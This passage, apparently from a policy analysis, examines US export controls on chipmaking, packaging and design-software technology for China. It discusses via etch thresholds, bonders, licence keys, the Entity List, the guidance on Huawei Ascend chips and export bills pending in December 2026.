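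| Step | What BIS added in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Etching via holes | Machines for holes at least 10 times as deep as they are wide, if they are also fast and even |
| Grinding the wafer thin | nothing |
| Exposing the vias from the back | Etching machines that remove an exact thickness and correct for uneven grinding |
| Bonding dies or wafers | nothing |
| Inspection | Machines that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned 300 mm wafers |

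An older and much less restrictive entry on the control list covers general chipmaking equipment, and it may include some grinders and bonders when the buyer is a restricted company or an advanced plant.

The entry covers a via etcher only if it meets every condition, including an etch rate above 7 micrometres a minute and a variation of less than 2%. A hole 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep takes about 7 minutes at that rate, and 10 minutes on a machine that etches 5 micrometres a minute, which falls outside the entry. A Chinese packager could therefore do the same work by buying about 40% more of the slower machines. BIS chose these thresholds to spare older processes while covering the machines that volume production needs, so the control raises the cost of the technique more than it prevents its use.

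The inspection limit has little to do with ordinary packaging. SJ Semiconductor's smallest solder bumps are 12 micrometres wide, nearly 600 times the defect size specified in the entry. BIS aimed that entry at transistor production, and chose not to impose a countrywide licence requirement because it decided the machines had enough legitimate uses in older plants.

The controls also depend on where a machine is shipped from. BIS generally exempts tools shipped from certain allied countries that can impose their own controls, as long as the exporter is not Chinese-owned. These countries include Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea. This probably explains why US controls cover via etchers from Lam Research, an American company, but not those from Tokyo Electron. The rule reaches very widely in other countries, because BIS presumes that any tool on the control list with at least one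 chip inside contains a product of US technology. It presumes this because nearly all chip plants use American machines.

### Would a control on bonders work?

Hybrid bonding looks like a good target for export controls because so few companies make the machines. Bits&Chips' *Besi’s blue ocean is slowly turning redder* describes the Dutch company Besi as TSMC's only qualified supplier of hybrid bonders for high-volume production, though that may not last. Raaijmakers (2026), in *Korea’s hybrid-bonding push targets Besi*, counts four competing South Korean projects to build such machines. Controls would need support from the Netherlands now, and soon from South Korea as well.

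A control on bonders would also have to cover machines that bond whole wafers. A control on Besi's machines alone would not affect Huawei's folded Kirin or Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000. Besi's machines place individual dies, while both products are made by bonding whole wafers, with machines of a type sold by Tokyo Electron and Austria's EV Group, among others.

Controlling die bonders could still make a stacked AI chip much more expensive. If 30% of dies the size of the Ascend 950's work, bonding whole wafers turns 200 dies into 9 working two-die stacks. Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones gives 30, minus any that fail during bonding. Without die bonders, Huawei would therefore need about three times as much of SMIC's scarce wafer area for each stack. The gap shrinks if Huawei can switch off faulty blocks and still use the die, but it is a stronger reason to control die bonders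 than anything in Huawei's current phones.

Today's HBM depends on a simpler machine, the thermocompression bonder, which uses heat and pressure to join memory dies through solder bumps. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) relayed an unconfirmed Chinese report that Hanmi, a South Korean maker, had told Chinese customers it would stop shipments. A control on these machines would make it harder for CXMT to stack dies, which is much of the difficulty of making HBM, but Chinese companies have already had years to buy them.

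### Chinese replacements

Naura and AMEC, China's best-known makers of etching machines, both sell models for through-silicon vias, and the Chinese company Piotech sells wafer bonders. Chinese suppliers dominated the SEMICON China trade fair in 2026 while Applied Materials and ASML kept a low profile, according to DIGITIMES's *US MATCH Act tightens chip tool controls*. A strong presence at a trade fair is weak evidence of how many wafers a supplier's machines ruin. SJ Semiconductor's experience is better evidence, because it is trying out Chinese machines but still warns investors about the supply of foreign ones.

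Packaging is a relatively easy place for Chinese toolmakers to start because its features are much larger than transistors. A tool that etches vias slightly unevenly may still be usable, and a second machine can make up for a slow one. It is harder for the same firms to replace the tools used for SMIC's most closely spaced layers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tries to slow Chinese toolmakers by restricting the parts they can buy. Suppliers need a licence for any item on the control list that they know a Chinese-owned company will use to develop or produce specified chipmaking tools. Until December 2024, this requirement covered only tools for the "front end", the stages before packaging. BIS removed that limit because it worried that a toolmaker could order parts for a packaging machine and put them into a more sensitive one.

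The US government's AI Action Plan would go further and control subsystems, according to a June briefing by ESD Alliance (2026), an association of design-software companies. Controls on subsystems, such as the pumps, power supplies and gas valves inside chipmaking machines, would hurt Chinese toolmakers, which still rely on imports for these parts. Compliance would be hard to verify, since many of the parts also go into ordinary industrial equipment and pass through distributors.

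### Should tool controls extend to 28 nm?

BIS could extend its tool controls from the 14/16 nm generation to 28 nm, but China could still make most of the older silicon that supports an AI processor. Interposers and power-delivery parts need only much older processes, and China already has many production lines that run them.

The better argument for a 28 nm limit is that equipment sold to a 28 nm plant could be diverted to making more advanced chips. A 28 nm plant uses immersion lithography, the most precise kind of deep-ultraviolet printing, and SMIC makes its 7 nm-class chips with the same kind of machine by repeating the patterning steps. If a control covered every plant at 28 nm and below, officials would no longer have to establish what each one makes.

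Suppliers are currently responsible for much of that work. BIS tells them to investigate if an older-node plant orders equipment designed for advanced chips, or if the plant is physically connected to a building that makes advanced chips. BIS treats two connected buildings as one unless the supplier can show otherwise, since wafers could pass between them.

BIS has also tried supervised sales. A licence exception created in December 2024 allows certain restricted plants to buy older equipment if they do not make advanced chips. The supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the plant is not using the machine for advanced production. Only one company qualified at first. BIS learns more from these reports than it would from an ordinary sale, but they come from suppliers, who have an interest in keeping the customer.

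A 28 nm limit would cost foreign toolmakers a large part of their Chinese business, because most of China's planned expansion is in older chips. It would also guarantee customers for Chinese toolmakers in the part of the market where their machines are most likely to be good enough.

Tariffs are the main US measure against the older chips themselves. Section 301 of the Trade Act lets the government impose them in response to unfair trade practices, and it has charged a 50% tariff on Chinese semiconductors since January 2025. In December 2025, after an investigation into older chips, the US Trade Representative added a second tariff but set it at zero until June 2027. From December 2027, another law will bar federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from SMIC, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC, with some exceptions.

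These measures could reduce the income from older chips that Chinese foundries can spend on newer ones, although many Chinese chips reach the United States inside finished products, to which a tariff on loose chips does not apply. The measures have almost no direct effect on AI packages, because an interposer made near Shanghai for a data centre in Guizhou never crosses the US border.

### Design software

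The United States has a stronger position in design software, because American companies supply most of the leading programs. BIS has restricted several types that matter for Chinese packages:

- **Packaging software.** Exporters need a licence to send China programs for designing packages with several dies, if the programs handle complex three-dimensional layouts and simulate how signals interfere with one another.
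- **Multiple patterning.** A separate entry covers programs that prepare a circuit for the repeated patterning on which SMIC depends.
- **Computational lithography.** The same entry covers programs that adjust the pattern on a mask so that the printed lines come out right.

Suppliers also need a licence to provide any chip-design software covered by US rules if they know the customer will use it to design an advanced chip for production in China. This applies to Huawei and also to a Chinese start-up that has SMIC make its 14 nm chip. LogicFolding depends particularly on such software, because the software has to treat two dies as one circuit.

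Software is hard to stop at a border, but companies usually sell it through licence keys that expire. In 2024, BIS confirmed that a key falls under the same controls as the program it unlocks. If a customer is added to the Entity List after buying a program, the supplier needs permission to send the next key. Each renewal also gives suppliers a chance to check who is using their software. Controls on keys don't prevent the use of cracked copies or of older versions with permanent licences.

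Online access is another weak point. The ESD Alliance briefing says that providing software as an online service is not in itself an export, although downloading the software or using it to create controlled technology may be. A Chinese designer could in principle use design software that stays on an American server. The rules on knowingly supporting advanced chips may still cover this, but an explicit rule on remote use, like the one BIS wrote for AI chips in November 2026, would leave less to interpretation.

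The US government briefly tried a much broader restriction. In May 2025, it told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell it to China, then lifted the requirement in early July during trade talks. Five weeks was too short to show what a lasting ban would do, but it gave Chinese designers a reason to try domestic software. Huawei had already said in 2023 that it and its partners had developed design tools for 14 nm and above.

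### Sanctioning the packagers

SJ Semiconductor has been on the Entity List since 2020, but its multi-die packaging business has still grown rapidly, so listing a packager does not necessarily shut it down. Licences, existing equipment and suppliers outside US rules help it keep operating. BIS could apply the stricter controls on foreign-made tools to SJ Semiconductor by name. This would most affect its access to etching and deposition machines. It would not affect resins, substrates and other materials, which the tool rule does not cover.

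Listing also requires BIS to keep up with new subsidiaries, at least while its rule on firms half owned by listed companies remains suspended.

Tongfu was not on any US export control list as of April 2026, according to Wilcox. Listing the company would be a much bigger step because AMD relies on it for packaging. BIS could reduce the damage by licensing AMD's work and refusing other orders, but it would then need to know whose chips are on which production line. AMD could help, since it owns 15% of the two plants and has its own orders to account for. Inspectors would still need access to Tongfu's other business, and one of the plants is in China.

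### Know-how that has already left

AMD's permanent licence to Tongfu shows how packaging technology could leave the United States without much scrutiny. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, did not examine the 2016 sale because it counted as a routine restructuring. Wilcox notes that it is unsettled whether the committee can now review technology licences granted before Congress widened its powers in 2018. Wilcox also raises the possibility of approving only packagers that hold no irrevocable licences from American companies. That would change little for Tongfu, since Chinese-owned packagers already cannot win approval.

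Wilcox concludes that current rules do not restrict how Tongfu uses AMD's technology for other customers. But American technology remains subject to US export law wherever it is, and a change of user or purpose within a country can count as a transfer that needs a licence. A private contract cannot override a government restriction. BIS could therefore try to write a new rule forbidding the use of the technology on Huawei's chips, though the rule might not work in practice.

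Proving a violation would be very difficult. After ten years, Tongfu's engineers have presumably combined AMD's methods with their own, and no test on a finished package can separate the two. The United States has a better chance of controlling know-how that has not yet left the country. It could review licences, joint ventures and technical support for packaging before the companies agree to them, though this would slow ordinary deals.

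### Using Ascend chips

In May 2025, BIS issued guidance aimed at finished chips. It warned that Chinese chips above the US performance limits, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, had probably been made in violation of export rules. Such chips almost certainly depend on American software or machines, so their makers would have needed a licence. US law also forbids people to buy, use, finance or service an item if they know that a violation has occurred. The guidance allowed people to take chips apart to study them.

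An early version of the announcement said that using the chips "anywhere in the world" violated US rules, but BIS soon removed the phrase. The legal argument still has no obvious geographical limit. The Ascend 950 is newer than the guidance, but its TPP of 8,000 puts it in the same position.

The guidance has little force inside China, where the government threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry it out. It can influence data-centre operators elsewhere, especially those that also want Nvidia's chips. Days after the guidance was issued, Malaysia announced plans for a Huawei Ascend system, then withdrew the announcement within 24 hours under US pressure, as Wilcox reports. A company that rents time on an Ascend over the internet is much harder to detect than a public project like this one, and Huawei Cloud now offers that service outside China.

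Even perfect enforcement of the guidance abroad would not reduce the number of chips Huawei makes. As long as Huawei cannot produce enough for its customers at home, keeping Ascends out of foreign data centres may leave more of them in China. The guidance therefore does more to protect American sales abroad than to limit Chinese computing power.

### Bills and allied measures in December 2026

Congress is close to passing new controls in the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, approved adding three export bills, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. By 9 December, all three were in the House's final version, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) predicted a vote within days.

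Two of the bills mainly concern American chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. Neither bill would stop a Chinese company from making packages, and the AI Overwatch Act would probably increase demand for Huawei's.

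The Match Act matters more for Chinese packages because it covers chipmaking equipment, where it aims to bring other countries' controls closer to American ones. Japan has controlled immersion lithography machines since July 2023 and the Netherlands since September 2024, but allied rules still differ on other tools and on plants that make older chips. Removing those differences would end an unfair disadvantage for American toolmakers, whose customers can now switch to a Japanese or Dutch machine.

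Allied governments and industry may resist. SEMI, the association that the ESD Alliance belongs to, wants narrow controls agreed among several countries. Last year, with White House support, Nvidia led a successful campaign against a similar measure, the Gain AI Act. In July, Beijing denounced the plan to add the three bills, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

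China can also retaliate. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that China has already restricted exports of critical minerals, and that regulations issued in April 2026 combined its separate trade weapons into one system. CSIS thinks broad US legislation against Chinese chipmakers and their foreign suppliers would almost certainly make Beijing use these powers sooner. Mineral shortages would affect European and American manufacturers, including those that supply AI data centres.

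### Do controls speed up the replacement of American technology?

William Reinsch, a trade specialist who wrote the CSIS column on packaging, distinguishes two ways for China to respond. It can "design out" American technology by finding another supplier, for example by replacing a Lam etcher with one from AMEC. It can also "design around" the technology by developing a method that does not need it, such as bonding memory to 14 nm logic to avoid both HBM and a finer process.

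Reinsch accepts that the controls slowed China in the short term and that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. He is concerned that, over several years, the controls will accelerate Chinese efforts and American firms will lose customers, leaving them less revenue to spend on the research that keeps them ahead. Two years into the controls, he found that chipmakers had lost little revenue but toolmakers had lost more. He expected the losses to grow as the rules covered more chips.

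CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* notes that China also became very strong in solar panels and electric cars, where no comparable controls pushed it to replace foreign technology. An impressive Chinese machine is therefore weak evidence that controls led China to develop it. Measuring the controls' effect would require knowing how quickly China would have developed the machine if it could still buy the foreign one, which nobody can observe.

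Supporters of the controls can also point to how far behind China remains. Two years after the first rules, SemiAnalysis put the gap in advanced logic at about five years, based partly on the time between TSMC's first 7 nm process in 2018 and SMIC's N+2 process shipping in 2023. SMIC's N+3 reached phones in late 2025, about five years after TSMC began volume production of N6, which has a similar density, so by this rough measure the gap has stayed about the same.

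SemiAnalysis sees enforcement as the main weakness, citing widespread evasion by Chinese firms and easy workarounds for Western toolmakers. The TSMC dies that reached Huawei support that view. But rules that came late have also mattered, because Chinese firms bought millions of foreign HBM stacks while the sale was still legal. Epoch AI estimates that about 44% of the computing power Huawei will produce this year depends on foreign HBM, most of it from inventories built up by the end of 2025.

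Reinsch's objection is strongest for grinders, cutting machines and ordinary packaging tools, which Chinese firms are already learning to replace. A new control on these tools would cost foreign suppliers sales and might delay Chinese packagers only briefly. The objection is weaker for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, because China has had strong reasons to build a substitute for years and still has none in production. HBM falls between these cases. CXMT can make it, but as long as most of its newest stacks fail to meet specifications, each year of delay still deprives Huawei of a large number of chips.
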